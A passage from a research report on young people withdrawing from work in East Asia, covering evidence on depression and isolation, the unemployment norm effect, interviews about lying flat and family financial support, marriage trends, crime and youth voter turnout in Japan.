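The 2025 survey has the same weakness. Choi Hong-il, the researcher who led it, called for a nationally representative survey to establish how common seclusion is (Jung 2025, *60% of reclusive youth in Korea have considered suicide*). The survey also included many respondents of school age, whose troubles had little to do with jobs.

Studies with better sampling have less extreme findings, although their questions also differ. The Korea Times (2023) reported that in Kim Seong-a's study, fewer than half (44%) of isolated young people were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their lives.

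The national survey is the best of the four because its interviewers visited a random sample of 14,966 people. *Unmet Health Care Use Among Socially Withdrawn Youth (Hikikomori) in South Korea* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2025) uses it to compare 397 people who mostly stayed at home with everyone else. Withdrawn people were more likely to feel they needed professional help for their mental health, and four times as likely to have gone without help they needed (10.3% against 2.6%). The question about needing help must have been easy to say yes to, since half of all young people did. In-person interviews also tend to miss people who will not come to the door, which may be why only 22 of the 397 never or hardly ever left home.

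Choi and colleagues found that 50.5% of people who had been withdrawn for less than six months felt a need for care, the same share as among people who were not withdrawn. Among people withdrawn for longer, the share was 71.0%. Seclusion may wear people down, or those in the best position may leave the group first, as with long-term job-seekers. For example, if 100 people withdrew, 50 of them already needing help, and 30 of the others returned to ordinary life within six months, 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%, would need help.

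### Staying at home and being alone

A 2022 survey by Seoul's city government separates withdrawal from social isolation, which most studies lump together. Kim, Jang and Park (2025), in *Associations between social isolation, withdrawal, and depressive symptoms in young adults*, analyzed answers from 5,513 people aged 19 to 39. They counted people as withdrawn if they had mostly stayed at home for at least six months and were neither working, studying nor looking for work. People were isolated if, for at least six months, they had had nobody to turn to for help or had almost never met anyone outside the family. A person could be either, both or neither. The table combines their figures for men and women.

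| Group | People | Share with symptoms of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Neither withdrawn nor isolated | About 5,000 | 25% |
| Withdrawn only | 91 | 49% |
| Isolated only | About 320 | 58% |
| Both | 84 | 57% |

Kim and colleagues then adjusted for income, education, health, past experiences and other differences. Isolation was still associated with roughly double the odds of depression among men and triple among women (the odds are the number of people with symptoms divided by the number without). Withdrawal without isolation was no longer associated with depression. This matters for forecasts because it suggests that a young person who stays home without work but has friends to call on may be no more depressed than similar people who go out to work.

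Only 91 people were withdrawn without being isolated, though, and the estimates for them are so imprecise that their true odds of depression could be half or double everyone else's. The adjustment may also have hidden some of the harm from withdrawal. It controlled for poor health, how often people went out and whether they took psychiatric medication, among other things. If staying at home damages someone's health and leads to a prescription, comparing them only with people who have the same health and the same prescription hides that damage. Before adjustment, withdrawn people with friends were twice as likely to have symptoms as people who were neither withdrawn nor isolated. The true difference probably lies between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

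*Association Between Loneliness and Hikikomori Symptoms*, a pooled analysis of eight studies, also found that lonelier people had more hikikomori symptoms, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation comes from how the symptoms are measured, because a common hikikomori questionnaire asks about a lack of emotional support.

### Illness before and after withdrawal

Clinicians call seclusion "secondary" when a psychiatric disorder explains it and "primary" when none does (*Case report: hikikomori syndrome in Italy*). If most cases were secondary, seclusion would mainly be a sign of illness, and neither the job market nor AI would have much to do with it.

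Some people are clearly ill before they withdraw. In the South Korean surveys of resting people described earlier, roughly a quarter gave illness or psychological difficulties as a reason for not working. In Japan, Yong and Nomura studied 58 hikikomori among 3,287 people aged 15 to 39, and Young (2019), in *New insights into "hikikomori"*, reports that 22 of the 58 (37.9%) had received psychiatric treatment. This does not show whether illness or withdrawal came first, since some of the 22 may have first seen a doctor after years at home, and some of the other 36 may have been ill without seeing one. Yong and Nomura also excluded people diagnosed with schizophrenia, which lowers the share.

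Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence, but they disagree. Ye and colleagues describe two earlier ones, both of adults across a wide range of ages. In one, Japanese office workers with stronger hikikomori tendencies later became more depressed. In the other, depression came first and seclusion followed. The office-worker study used the plain cross-lagged method, which can't separate the effects of withdrawal from lasting differences in temperament. The other used a newer version, which requires at least three rounds of questions. It estimates each person's usual levels of withdrawal and depression, then tests whether an unusually withdrawn period is followed by an unusually depressed one, or the reverse.

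Ye and colleagues used the newer version on 1,560 people aged 15 to 29 in Hong Kong who regularly played online games. When those under 25 were more withdrawn than usual, they tended to be more depressed than usual six months later, with an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. Depression was not followed by more withdrawal. Among those aged 25 to 29, neither predicted the other. More withdrawn people were also more depressed, but this was a lasting difference between people.

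This is the best evidence that withdrawal itself does harm, but it is fragile. Only 408 of the 1,560 participants answered all three rounds, and the more withdrawn gamers were more likely to drop out. When Ye and colleagues analyzed all ages together, the effect disappeared, and when they treated age as continuous instead of splitting the sample at 25, they found no sign that the effect changed with age. All the participants were gamers, and few would have met a clinical definition of hikikomori.

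Other research covers young people not in education, employment or training (NEETs), whether or not they are secluded. *Trapped in a Gray Zone of Isolation*, an interview study of South Korean NEETs, cites longitudinal evidence that being NEET in adolescence predicts worse mental health in early adulthood, most markedly new suicidal behavior. Because the behavior is new, it cannot have caused the person to drop out, although an earlier problem may have caused both.

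A substantial minority of secluded people seem to have been ill before they withdrew, and seclusion probably makes depression somewhat worse in young people. The size of this effect is unknown for the people most relevant to this report, who were well when they withdrew and did so because effort no longer seemed worthwhile.

### What hurts: income, structure, company or standing

If withdrawal from work harms people, forecasters need to know which part of it causes the harm, because a government can replace lost income with payments more easily than it can replace a lost sense of purpose.

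In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied unemployment in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. With Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, she found that villagers borrowed fewer library books than before, although they had much more free time, and that the men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street. The prevailing mood was resignation. Jahoda later argued that a job, besides providing pay, structures people's days, brings them into contact with others outside the family, ties them to a shared purpose, gives them a place in society and keeps them active. In her view, people do not take jobs for these other benefits, but they miss them when they lose the job.

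Lost income explains only part of the harm. Even after adjusting for income, economists find that unemployed people in Canada, the United States, Britain and Germany are clearly less satisfied with life than people with jobs. In East Asia, parents often pay the bills, which should make lost income matter less. Yong and Nomura found no link between hikikomori and social class in Japan. In South Korea, Choi and colleagues found that 53% of withdrawn young people lived in low-income households, compared with 42% of other young people. Low income could lead to withdrawal or result from having one fewer earner at home.

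Many people who withdraw lose their daily routine. In the 2025 South Korean survey, Jung reports, 56.7% of respondents had day and night reversed and only 25.5% ate regularly. Depression also disturbs sleep and appetite, so these figures cannot show whether losing a timetable made people ill. Someone who leaves a job to study in a cram school loses an income but keeps a timetable, so the many South Koreans who moved from resting to studying in 2026 offer a promising comparison. Their satisfaction before and after the move would help to separate the effect of having a timetable from that of having an income.

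Lack of company is the explanation with the strongest support in the Korean data, because in Seoul isolation was associated with depression after adjustment, while staying at home was not. It would also explain why secluded people seem to fare worst, since seclusion is the only form of withdrawal that by definition cuts people off from others.

**Standing**, meaning a person's place in the eyes of others, is harder to measure but comes up often in what withdrawn people report. Young South Koreans who had shut themselves in told the news agency Yonhap in 2026 that they had been weeded out of society and felt guilty toward their parents. Yong and Nomura found that hikikomori were most distinguished by difficulties with other people, such as dread of meeting someone they knew or of what others might think of them, and suggested that they feared being seen in their present situation. *Basic psychological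 needs and parental bonding in Italian adults* reports that, in a small, self-selected sample, people who felt incompetent tended to be more severely withdrawn.

*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, tests the effect of social standing by following people into retirement in a long-running German household survey. People who went from a job to a pension were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. Those who went from long-term unemployment to a pension became considerably more satisfied, though their days hardly changed. Hetschko and colleagues concluded that unemployment hurts partly because it breaks the norm that people should work, which no longer applies once they retire.

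Lost structure or company doesn't easily explain why unemployed people feel better when they retire, since a pension restores neither. A change in standing might explain it, but retirement also ends the duty to apply for jobs and the worry about whether benefits will continue, and either could bring relief on its own. A 25-year-old at home lacks the pensioner's respectable label and the many people who share it. Some young Chinese have made up a label, "full-time child," that makes living with one's parents sound something like a job, but there seems to be no study of whether it makes anyone feel better.

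### The norm effect and its limits

If unemployment hurts because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark tested this with British survey data in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003). Unemployed people reported higher wellbeing when unemployment was higher in their region, or when their partner or others in the household were out of work. Economists call this pattern the norm effect.

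Later findings are mixed. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, by Clark, Knabe and Rätzel, found that the gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs was smaller where regional unemployment was higher, for men but not women. Higher unemployment lowered satisfaction for both groups of men, and lowered it more for those with jobs. Researchers have reported norm effects in Australia, South Africa and Switzerland, but a study that followed the same European regions over time did not find that the gap narrowed when unemployment rose.

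A higher unemployment rate also changes who is unemployed. In good times, many unemployed people have poor health or other problems that would make them unhappy anyway. In a slump, healthy and sociable people lose their jobs too, so the average satisfaction of the unemployed rises even if no one feels better. Surveys that follow the same people reduce this problem by comparing each person's satisfaction before and after losing a job.

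Japan and South Korea would be good places to test the norm effect, since expectations about work are strong and rates of withdrawal have changed a great deal, but comparable tests there are hard to find. South Korea's national youth survey runs every two years and asks about health, work and how often people go out, so researchers could check whether resting people are less unhappy in regions or age groups where resting is common. They would still have to allow for the difference between losing a job and no longer looking for one. Neighbors may forgive a man laid off when a factory closes much sooner than someone who has stopped looking, because he still wants to work, as the norm expects, and there are no jobs.

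### If withdrawal became normal

If the norm effect holds for people who withdraw, each of them would suffer less as their numbers grew, but the total harm could still rise. For example, if 5 people in 100 withdraw and each loses 2 points of life satisfaction, the total loss is 10 points, but if 40 withdraw and each loses 1 point, the total is 40.

Less shame would also weaken the pressure to return to work. *Can Subjective Well-Being Predict Unemployment Length?* uses 16 rounds of the British household survey that Clark used. People who lost a job became less happy, but the fall was smaller if their peers were unemployed too. They searched harder when they expected a job to make them much happier, so where unemployment was common they searched less and stayed out of work longer. In the effort model, this means that *s*, the value of life without striving, would rise as more people withdrew.

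A small change could then lead to a large rise in withdrawal. Take the graduate from the previous section, for whom striving was worth 30 points and life at home 20. Suppose life at home gains 3 points for every 10 people in 100 who withdraw, because it is less shameful and there is more company in the daytime. When 10 in 100 have withdrawn, life at home is worth 23 points and the graduate keeps trying. Once 34 in 100 have withdrawn, it is worth just over 30 and the graduate stops, which raises the value of stopping for the next person. The numbers are invented, and the British study doesn't show whether the real effect is large enough to produce such a tipping point. The fall in resting among young South Koreans in 2026 suggests that no runaway process was under way there.

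If withdrawal from work became normal, the effect on wellbeing would depend on which loss matters most. If the main loss is social standing, shame would fade. Company might become easier to find because more friends would be free on weekday afternoons, or harder if those friends stayed in their own rooms. People would still lack structure unless they made their own timetables, as students and many pensioners do. If the main loss is income, the outcome would depend on whether anyone was left to pay for their support, which we cannot infer from the norm effect.

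No study has observed a society in which most young people have withdrawn from work. Research on the norm effect covers places where perhaps one in five workers, at most, was unemployed and nearly everyone still expected to work again. No study has followed healthy young people from their last job or exam through several years of withdrawal and back, which would be needed to separate harm from relief. Researchers also have no agreed scale for measuring the active form of lying flat, the form most likely to suit people.

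## Interviews and household studies: how withdrawn young people live and who supports them

Interviews, fieldwork and online posts are the best evidence of what withdrawn young people do all day, who supports them financially and how they justify withdrawing. A labor survey can record that a 27-year-old man is inactive, but it takes a conversation to learn that he spends his mornings watching stray cats in a park and that his parents think he is in class.

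Interviews, news stories and online posts are poor evidence of how common these experiences are. People who agree to talk differ from people who don't, and the most secluded talk to almost nobody. Journalists look for striking cases. People also explain their choices afterwards, so "I stopped because the system is rigged" may be what someone believed when they quit or what they concluded a year later. People choose what to show online, and someone who posts about the sunshine may not mention the money their family sends.

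### The post that made lying flat famous

In April 2021 Luo Huazhong, a former factory worker, posted a short text on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba whose title translates as "Lying flat is justice". The post is no longer online, but Global Voices' *Lying down flat as passive resistance in China* (2021) preserves its wording. Luo wrote that he had not worked for more than two years and saw nothing wrong with that. He attributed the pressure he felt mostly to people comparing themselves with one another and to his elders' traditional ideas. He added that he could sleep in a barrel in the sun like Diogenes or think in a cave like Heraclitus.

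*These Chinese Millennials Are ‘Chilling,’ and Beijing Isn’t Happy* (Chen, 2021), a New York Times article, describes how Luo lived. About five years earlier, he had quit the factory and cycled 1,300 miles from Sichuan to Tibet. For him, "not working" meant having no regular job, and he got by on odd jobs and about $60 a month (then roughly 390 yuan) from his savings. When journalists found him, he was 31 and living in a village near Hangzhou, where he grew vegetables, kept chickens and ducks, and ate a lot of noodles.

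Global Times' *China's Generation Z shouts 'lie down' amid increasing pressure* (2021) attributes a budget of two meals a day, under 200 yuan a month and one or two months' work a year to someone nicknamed Xiaoxin, who was imagining such a life. People often credit this budget to Luo, who had tried living cheaply for years. Luo's budget was larger, but it still would not cover rent in a city or a serious illness.

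Luo later asked an interviewer what he would gain by striving. In the effort model's terms, he doubted the prize was worth having, whatever his chance of winning it, so more vacancies would not have brought him back.

### What people mean by it

In *Tangping (Lying Flat)*, the sociologist Jean-Louis Rocca (2025) set out to learn what other people meant by the phrase. He and two colleagues recorded 25 interviews with Chinese students and professionals who had studied in France. Rocca also held 62 unrecorded conversations in Chinese cities between 2023 and 2025, mostly with students and academics.

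People described as "lying flat" live in very different ways. Some move to the countryside, or to the northeast, where flats are cheap, and sell things online. One interviewee gave up physics for psychology. Others stay abroad after graduating, or buy less. For most, lying flat is a state of mind, and it can mean little more than having an easier job and a free weekend. One interviewee told Rocca that it was "a way to reconquer time".

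"Lying flat" covers a wide range of behavior. In a survey that Rocca cites, Peng Jun and Yu Tao questioned 9,305 students at 23 Chinese colleges and universities, and 87% reported some lying-flat behavior. Only 3% had chosen to lie flat fully, which seems to mean changing how they lived. Most said they lay flat for 10 to 15 hours a week, about as much free time as a student has anyway. Counting the 87% as dropouts would overstate the number by a factor of nearly thirty.

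Rocca calls lying flat a phenomenon rather than a movement, because it has no leaders or organization and most of it is invisible from outside. The interviewees complained about bosses, exams and the duty to marry and consume far more than about the state, and they proposed no other social order. Yet Rocca thinks they are saying something by living this way, and that online discussion gives them a sense of company. The next section considers whether this amounts to protest.

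Whether young people can withdraw from work depends on money from their parents. Those from affluent families can turn down a career and still live comfortably, as long as they stay on good terms with their parents. Several students from poorer families told Rocca that they would like to lie flat but could not, because their whole family was depending on them. Students at the top universities rarely chose to lie flat either, because they still expected to succeed. Rocca's interviews suggest that withdrawal is easiest for people with some family money and middling prospects. This is plausible, but the interviews cover graduates best and include few manual workers.

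The clearest exception is a group of migrant workers around the Sanhe job agency in Shenzhen. Tian Feng and Lin Kaixuan, whose fieldwork Rocca summarizes, found mostly young men who had given up on factory shifts of twelve hours or more. They took casual work for a day, then spent three days in internet cafés, often sleeping rough. They could survive there on about 50 yuan a day. Many had broken with their families, so they could rely only on the next day's work. Two migrant workers whom Rocca interviewed in 2025 described feeling free but also depressed and useless.

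### Full-time children

Young Chinese began calling themselves full-time children around the end of 2022, and thousands joined a forum on the website Douban to compare arrangements. Many get an allowance as well as a home. CNN reported in 2023 on a 21-year-old in Luoyang whose parents paid her 6,000 yuan a month, a decent local wage, to run errands and care for a grandmother with dementia. The South China Morning Post described a 40-year-old woman who had left her job at a news agency after 15 years. Her parents gave her 4,000 yuan a month out of pensions of more than 10,000.

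It is debatable whether either woman has withdrawn from work. If the family in Luoyang had hired a carer, that person would count as employed. Many other full-time children are studying for civil service or postgraduate exams and use the label to cover a gap they expect to end.

Moving back in with parents does not always go smoothly. Of three people who told Rocca about doing so, one was happy and welcome. Another was depressed, and her parents were pleased to have her home at first, but less so over time. The third was glad at first, but relations at home later worsened. Some people hide from their parents that they have left work. The Straits Times' *The fake commute* (2026) describes Coco Li, 32, who left a state-owned property firm and was still hiding it from her mother six months later. She once nearly gave herself away by sharing a photo of a home-cooked lunch.

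### Dali

Young people who want to get away from both the office and their families often go to Dali, a lakeside town in the southwestern province of Yunnan. *The Reverse Migrants* (Ash, 2024) describes a photographer who was burnt out by Beijing and moved to a farmhouse in Dali.

Ma Yongjian, the man watching stray cats, also ended up in Dali. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 that he had stopped going to class halfway through a master's degree in computer science in Beijing. AI and layoffs at technology firms had convinced him that he would never find a good job. For months he did not tell his parents where he was. Ma gave up before he had a degree to apply with, so his belief about AI drove him out before any employer had rejected him, though the layoffs he had heard about were real.

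Young people who move to Dali for a slower life usually live on money from earlier, faster-paced work. The World of Chinese's *Remote Freedom* (2023) follows a technology worker, Way, who quit in 2020 to write online while travelling. In the first month he earned 1,713 yuan, about a tenth of his old salary, and began spending his savings of 200,000 yuan. At that income, spending 5,000 yuan a month would have used up his savings in about five years. Ran (2026), in *The Weight of Utopia*, compared posts about Dali on the social media app Rednote with fieldwork among young people from the local Bai minority. Ran found that the newcomers' freedom depended on capital they had already built up, and on locals who cooked, cleaned and served for a living.

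Few people have enough savings to stop working for good. *Meet a burned out 28-year-old who pays $168 a month* (Zhang, 2026) profiles one who thinks she does. Sasa Chen earned up to 700,000 yuan a year in Shanghai finance, saved 2 million and moved to a seaside development where fewer than one in five flats are occupied and rent is 1,200 yuan a month. If her investments return 2% a year, she has about 2,100 yuan a month left after rent. At 1%, closer to what Chinese banks now pay on deposits, she has under 500 and must start spending her savings. Zhang also met Ban Zhao, 29, who has cut back on work but not stopped. She lives in a small town in Yunnan and teaches yoga online with her boyfriend for less than 20 hours a week.

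By late 2026 some people in Dali were looking for jobs again. One of them, aged 31, told the Journal that a long time out of work makes it harder to recover the drive to work, according to EconoTimes. A former livestreamer had lost income because shoppers were spending less. Hindustan Times' *What I Learned in 'Dalifornia,' China's Laid-Back Capital of Doing Nothing* (2026), a reprint of the Journal's article, includes the view that most young Chinese do want to work. That fits with savings running out, but people who had settled happily may have seemed less newsworthy and been quoted less.

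### Recluses in Japan and South Korea

Secluded people are much harder to reach. For *Withdrawal and Belonging*, Julian (2026) wrote to hundreds of Japanese rehabilitation centers to ask for a long stay. Three replied and two agreed. Julian spent three weeks at one, a former staff dormitory in the mountains with about thirty rooms, most occupied by people aged 17 to 35.

Residents of the center have few obligations. Staff offer an activity twice a day, such as cooking, meditation or volunteering at a retirement home. Residents who help with cleaning earn wooden coins they can spend on homemade treats. Some residents left their rooms only to eat, while others sat talking until late. Most stayed for five years, some for ten, and several had lost track of how long they had been there.

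Twelve residents wrote about their lives for Julian, and none of them described withdrawing as a decision. They said they had gone through a period of stress or fear and retreated to recover. One woman compared herself to a drained battery. These accounts are very different from Luo's, and from the rational adaptation that CEIAS describes. But Julian noticed that residents often used the same vocabulary as the center's director, who believes that people withdraw to protect themselves from modern life, so they may have learned some of this account at the center. When Julian asked why the withdrawal had gone on so long, they froze or left the page blank.

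They often wrote about feeling guilty toward their families. One man, nearly 30, believed that his cousins had stopped coming to family gatherings because of him. Residents wanted almost any work so that they would no longer be a burden. Julian doubts that a job alone would end their isolation, since they could end up just as lonely in a city flat. Some former residents who had settled nearby kept visiting.

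For South Korea, the closest evidence from inside the household comes from parents. In 2024 the BBC visited a center in Gangwon province where parents of recluses spend three days in bare cells, with food passed through a hatch, to understand how their children live. One mother's 24-year-old son had done well in his first term at university, then shut himself in his room and stayed there for three years. Another mother's son had stopped speaking to her seven years earlier, and she came to understand his silence by reading notes written by other young recluses. Even these parents, who had sought help, had to guess at the motives of a child living in the same home, and it is harder still for researchers who depend on volunteers to learn them.

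### Who pays

Julian's center charges about ¥165,000 a month, and parents usually pay. A five-year stay costs nearly ¥10 million, which explains why the residents are young and their families fairly comfortable. Most withdrawn people live at home, which costs their parents far less.

Living at home is normal for young adults in the region, so it is a poor sign of withdrawal. The OECD found that 81% of South Koreans in their twenties lived with their parents in 2022, compared with an average of 50% across its members. In Japan, the statistician Nishi Fumihiko (西文彦) estimated that about 2.9 million unmarried people aged 35 to 44 lived with their parents in 2016. Only about half a million of them seemed to rely on their parents for basic needs. Parents' money can also support a job search as well as withdrawal. The Journal interviewed Jeremy Li, a 28-year-old in Jinan who had used up his savings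 and lived on his parents' money while he applied for about a hundred jobs.

The people described so far depend on very different sources of money.

| Who | Source of money | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Luo Huazhong | Odd jobs and about 390 yuan a month from savings | Illness, or the end of the savings |
| Sasa Chen | Returns on 2 million yuan | Low returns or rising prices |
| Sanhe day laborers | About one day's work in four | A lack of casual work |
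| The former news agency employee | 4,000 yuan a month from her parents' pensions | A parent's death |
| Residents of Julian's center | About ¥165,000 a month, usually from parents | Parents' retirement, illness or death |

Family money keeps young people's withdrawal from work out of public view. A young person with a home and regular meals has no urgent need to beg, steal, apply for benefits or protest. Parents and children both have reason to hide the situation out of shame, and any arguments about it happen at home. The Journal found young Chinese people more resigned than angry, and gave parents' help with living costs as one reason.

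Social workers in Japan coined the term "8050 problem" for parents in their eighties who support children in their fifties. In January 2018, an 82-year-old mother and her reclusive 52-year-old daughter were found dead in their flat in Sapporo. The mother had died first, and the daughter, who had not called for help, died a week or two later.

Most families have not reached that stage. In recent surveys by KHJ, Japan's association of hikikomori families, the average recluse has been in the mid to late thirties and the average parent in the sixties. In the early 2000s the average recluse was under 30, so the group has aged as its members stayed withdrawn. The label also exaggerates how many middle-aged recluses live off their parents. The Cabinet Office's 2018 survey of people aged 40 to 64 found 47 hikikomori, of whom 16 said a parent was the household's main earner and 14 said they were.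 If the same share of the estimated 613,000 hikikomori in that age group depended on their parents, that would be about 210,000 people, but with a sample this small the true number could easily be half that or half as much again.

Such a household loses its pension income in stages as the parents die. A Japanese couple in which the husband earned an average wage for forty years and the wife stayed at home receives about ¥235,000 a month, made up of two basic pensions of ¥70,000 and his earnings-related pension of ¥95,000. When the husband dies, the wife keeps her basic pension and three-quarters of his earnings-related one, about ¥141,000 a month. When she dies, a healthy adult child inherits none of the pension and is left with the house, if the family owned one, any savings, and state assistance.

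Support is more unequal in China. Retired urban employees receive pensions averaging well over 3,000 yuan a month, while most retired villagers get around 250. Urban parents can pay a full-time child a wage out of their pensions, but two retired farmers with 500 yuan a month between them cannot. Sanhe's day laborers come largely from villages where parents have pensions this small.

A person who withdraws from work at 25, with parents aged 55, might live on the parents' wages for ten years and their pensions for another twenty. Calm in the first decade is therefore weak evidence of calm in the third. Families also lose this support at different times, because parents die at different ages. If AI cut the earnings of people in their fifties as well as their children's prospects, many families could lose it within the same few years.

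### Marriage and children

A 27-year-old from Jiangsu province, out of work for the second time, told the Journal that love was a matter of feeling but marriage and children were "an economic problem". She and her boyfriend of five years had not solved that problem, and had lost at least five jobs between them.

Japanese men without secure work are much less likely to be married. In the government's 2017 employment survey, 59% of men aged 30 to 34 in regular jobs were married, compared with 22% of those in non-regular jobs. Some of the gap arises because illness or shyness can keep a man from both holding a job and finding a partner. Among women the pattern is reversed, since many wives take part-time work after marrying. The men of Sanhe described a similar link between work and marriage, telling researchers that without steady work or prospects, they had no hope of finding a wife.

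Fewer marriages mean fewer children in Japan and South Korea, because only about 2% of Japanese births and under 6% of South Korean ones occur outside marriage. South Korea's fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates, fell to 0.72 in 2023. In China, registered marriages fell from about 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024.

Insecure work explains only part of the decline in marriage and births. Both were falling in Japan long before the employment ice age. In a 2024 book on that generation, Kondo pointed out that women who left school late in the slump had slightly more children by the age of 40 than the women just ahead of them. South Korean births rose in 2024 and 2025 while youth employment kept falling. Couples were catching up on weddings delayed by the pandemic, and a large group born in the early 1990s had reached its thirties.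 Most South Koreans now marry in their thirties, so 24-year-olds who are resting now will not affect the marriage figures for years.

The decline in marriage also affects who will support withdrawn people in old age. A recluse of 50 may have a parent's pension to live on, but a person of 80 who never had secure work may have no children to help and, in Japan, may have paid little into a pension. Japan's National Pension pays half the full basic amount, or about ¥35,000 a month, to a person who was exempt from contributions for all forty years.

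## Elections, protests and opinion data: whether withdrawal brings calm or unrest

When parents financially support a child who has withdrawn from work, the problems stay within the family. Whether the country also stays politically calm depends on whether and how people act on their grievances after giving up on work.

### Exit and voice

The distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (protest) comes from Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which applied it to firms, organizations and states. Hirschman argued that loyalty makes people slower to leave, and that exit can weaken voice. For example, the Nigerian railway kept providing poor service after its customers could send goods by truck. Those who would have complained loudest switched first, so the managers felt little pressure to improve.

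This view predicts that youth withdrawal brings calm, because the graduates who feel most cheated by the job market stop competing, stay at home and lose touch with the workplaces, unions and student groups where protests start. The opposite prediction is that anger builds up during withdrawal. Withdrawn people have grievances, free time and little to lose, and they might take to the streets when something sets them off.

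A calm decade could mean either that withdrawal from work makes young people less likely to protest or that it is building up anger that will surface later. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at who votes and demonstrates. If withdrawal reduces protest, withdrawn people should do both less than working people of similar age and schooling, even in a crisis. If it builds up anger, they should make up a larger share of protesters than of the population. Both tests require knowing which voters and protesters have withdrawn from work, and police and pollsters rarely ask.

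Hirschman later wrote about a case in which exit encouraged voice. In 1989 thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary, and those who stayed could see this on West German television. They learned how many others were unhappy and how little the government could do about it, and many began to march. Withdrawal into a bedroom does not have this effect because nobody sees it, so a young man who has withdrawn may think he is the only one on his street.

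Lying flat is more public than seclusion, since people post about it. Those who lie flat make no demand and address nobody who could meet one, though some observers call it passive resistance. In Hirschman's terms it is exit, with people explaining why they left. Later extensions of his model use "neglect" for staying in an institution but putting in less effort, which fits those who lie flat in a job. Their posts may spread discontent, as the Chinese authorities fear, but posting a slogan and still going to work does not amount to unrest.

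### Retreat or crime

Varnum and Kwon (2016) proposed in *The Ecology of Withdrawal* that young people who fail to get ahead by approved routes tend to withdraw where resources are plentiful, and turn to theft, violence or other illegal ways of getting ahead where resources are scarce. Parents or the state will probably feed someone who stops trying in a rich country, but that person may go hungry in a poor one.

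Varnum and Kwon, both psychologists, drew two predictions from this. Rates of withdrawal should rise with a country's income per head and the generosity of its social assistance. People who score high on a questionnaire about their tendency to withdraw should end up secluded or jobless in rich countries but more often turn to crime in poor ones. They presented these as predictions because nobody had systematically compared rates across countries.

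They also offered an evolutionary explanation based on life history theory, which holds that harsh conditions favor "fast" strategies, such as taking risks and having children early, while safe conditions favor "slow" ones, such as long education. Japan is rich and crowded and has little infectious disease, all of which favor slow strategies. Young people who fail at a slow strategy in a place where a fast one would bring only disgrace may retreat to save their energy.

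The psychologists who had developed the questionnaire replied in *Evaluating Distal and Proximal Explanations for Withdrawal* (Norasakkunkit, Uchida and Takemura, 2017). They agreed that withdrawal needs resources but pointed out that the United States is rich and has a homicide rate about seven times the average of other high-income countries. High scorers on the questionnaire tended to have low social and economic status in both the United States and Japan, so living in a wealthy country does not guarantee that they have money at home. In Japan the state helps only those who have exhausted their own means and their family's. The psychologists think exclusion from good jobs comes first and loss of motivation follows. To test both accounts, they suggested surveying individuals in many countries at different levels of wealth.

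The finding about status is weaker than it looks, because the questionnaire measures attitudes, and a poor young man may score high and still go to work because his family needs his pay. But other evidence also counts against a simple version of the resource hypothesis. *Crime Scars* (Bell, Bindler and Machin, 2018) used the same kind of comparison as the Japanese studies of the employment ice age and found that Americans and Britons who left school in recessions were more likely to go on to a life of crime. Failure therefore led partly to crime even in rich countries. The day laborers of Sanhe in Shenzhen were poor and often cut off from their families, yet the fieldwork describes them mainly as drifting between casual work and internet cafés.

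Japan fits the hypothesis only after 2002. Police recorded about 2.85 million offenses that year, near the end of the employment ice age and after years of increase, but fewer than 600,000 in 2021. Some of the earlier rise came from changes in how police recorded complaints, and an aging population commits less crime anyway. Plentiful resources probably make withdrawal possible, but they do not seem to determine how many people choose it over crime.

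### Japan: turnout and the new right

Many young Japanese stopped voting at about the time the bubble burst. According to Japan's interior ministry (総務省), turnout among people in their twenties in lower-house elections was 66.7% in 1967, 57.8% in 1990 and 36.4% in 1996. Withdrawal from work does not seem to be the main reason, because turnout among people in their forties, most of whom had jobs, fell by 16 points between 1990 and 1996, compared with 21 points for those in their twenties. Disappointment with politics was widespread, though greater among the young.

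Turnout among people in their twenties recovered to 49.5% in 2009, when unemployment was near a record high and voters removed Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed almost without a break since 1955. It fell back to 32.6% by 2014. Economic hardship brought young people out to vote in 2009, though it had kept them at home in 1996. One difference was that the opposition could win in 2009.

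Turnout rose in Japan's upper-house election of July 2025, according to the interior ministry's sample of 188 polling districts. By the 2020s, many Japanese had assumed that young voters did not matter because older voters outnumbered them. The Diplomat (2025) quotes a mayor who said in 2022 that "even if every young person voted, it wouldn't make a difference."

| Age | 2022, upper house | 2024, lower house | 2025, upper house | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
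|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 30.8% | 31.0% | 42.6% | +11.9 points |
| 25–29 | 37.3% | 38.2% | 52.0% | +14.7 points |
| 30–34 | 43.8% | 44.1% | 56.1% | +12.3 points |
| 65–69 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 69.9% | +2.7 points |
| All voters | 52.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% | +6.5 points |

Withdrawn people cannot account for most of the rise in youth turnout between 2022 and 2025. According to official counts, about 2% of young Japanese are hikikomori and 2.5% are NEETs in the narrow Japanese sense. Even if the two groups did not overlap, and every member did not vote in 2022 but voted in 2025, they would have added 4.5 points to turnout. Turnout among people aged 25 to 29 rose by more than three times that.

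The surge has partly receded. In Tokyo, 48.8% of people aged 21 to 24 voted in July 2025, according to 東京都選挙管理委員会's *令和７年７月20日執行参議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要*, a summary by the city's election commission. The commission's *令和8年2月8日執行衆議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要* puts their turnout in the lower-house election of February 2026 at 40.0%. Turnout across all ages fell much less, from 61.5% to 59.2%. The two elections were for different chambers, and February is a poor month for voting, but young people are again the group most easily discouraged from voting. Even so, turnout in February 2026 was higher than in the 2024 lower-house election in every age group under 75.

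Many of the new votes went to new parties. Sanseito, a far-right party that Sohei Kamiya founded in 2020, won 12.55% of the vote in July 2025 and 7.44% in February 2026, according to La Brèche's *Japon : le parti Sanseitō ou la menace d'une bascule populiste* (2026). The sociologist César Castellvi told the magazine that Sanseito attracts dissatisfied people from the margins of society who rarely voted before. *Japan's Far Right Is Courting Young Voters* (Chang, 2026) attributes the party's appeal to its social media strategy, its speaking events and its attacks on the establishment.

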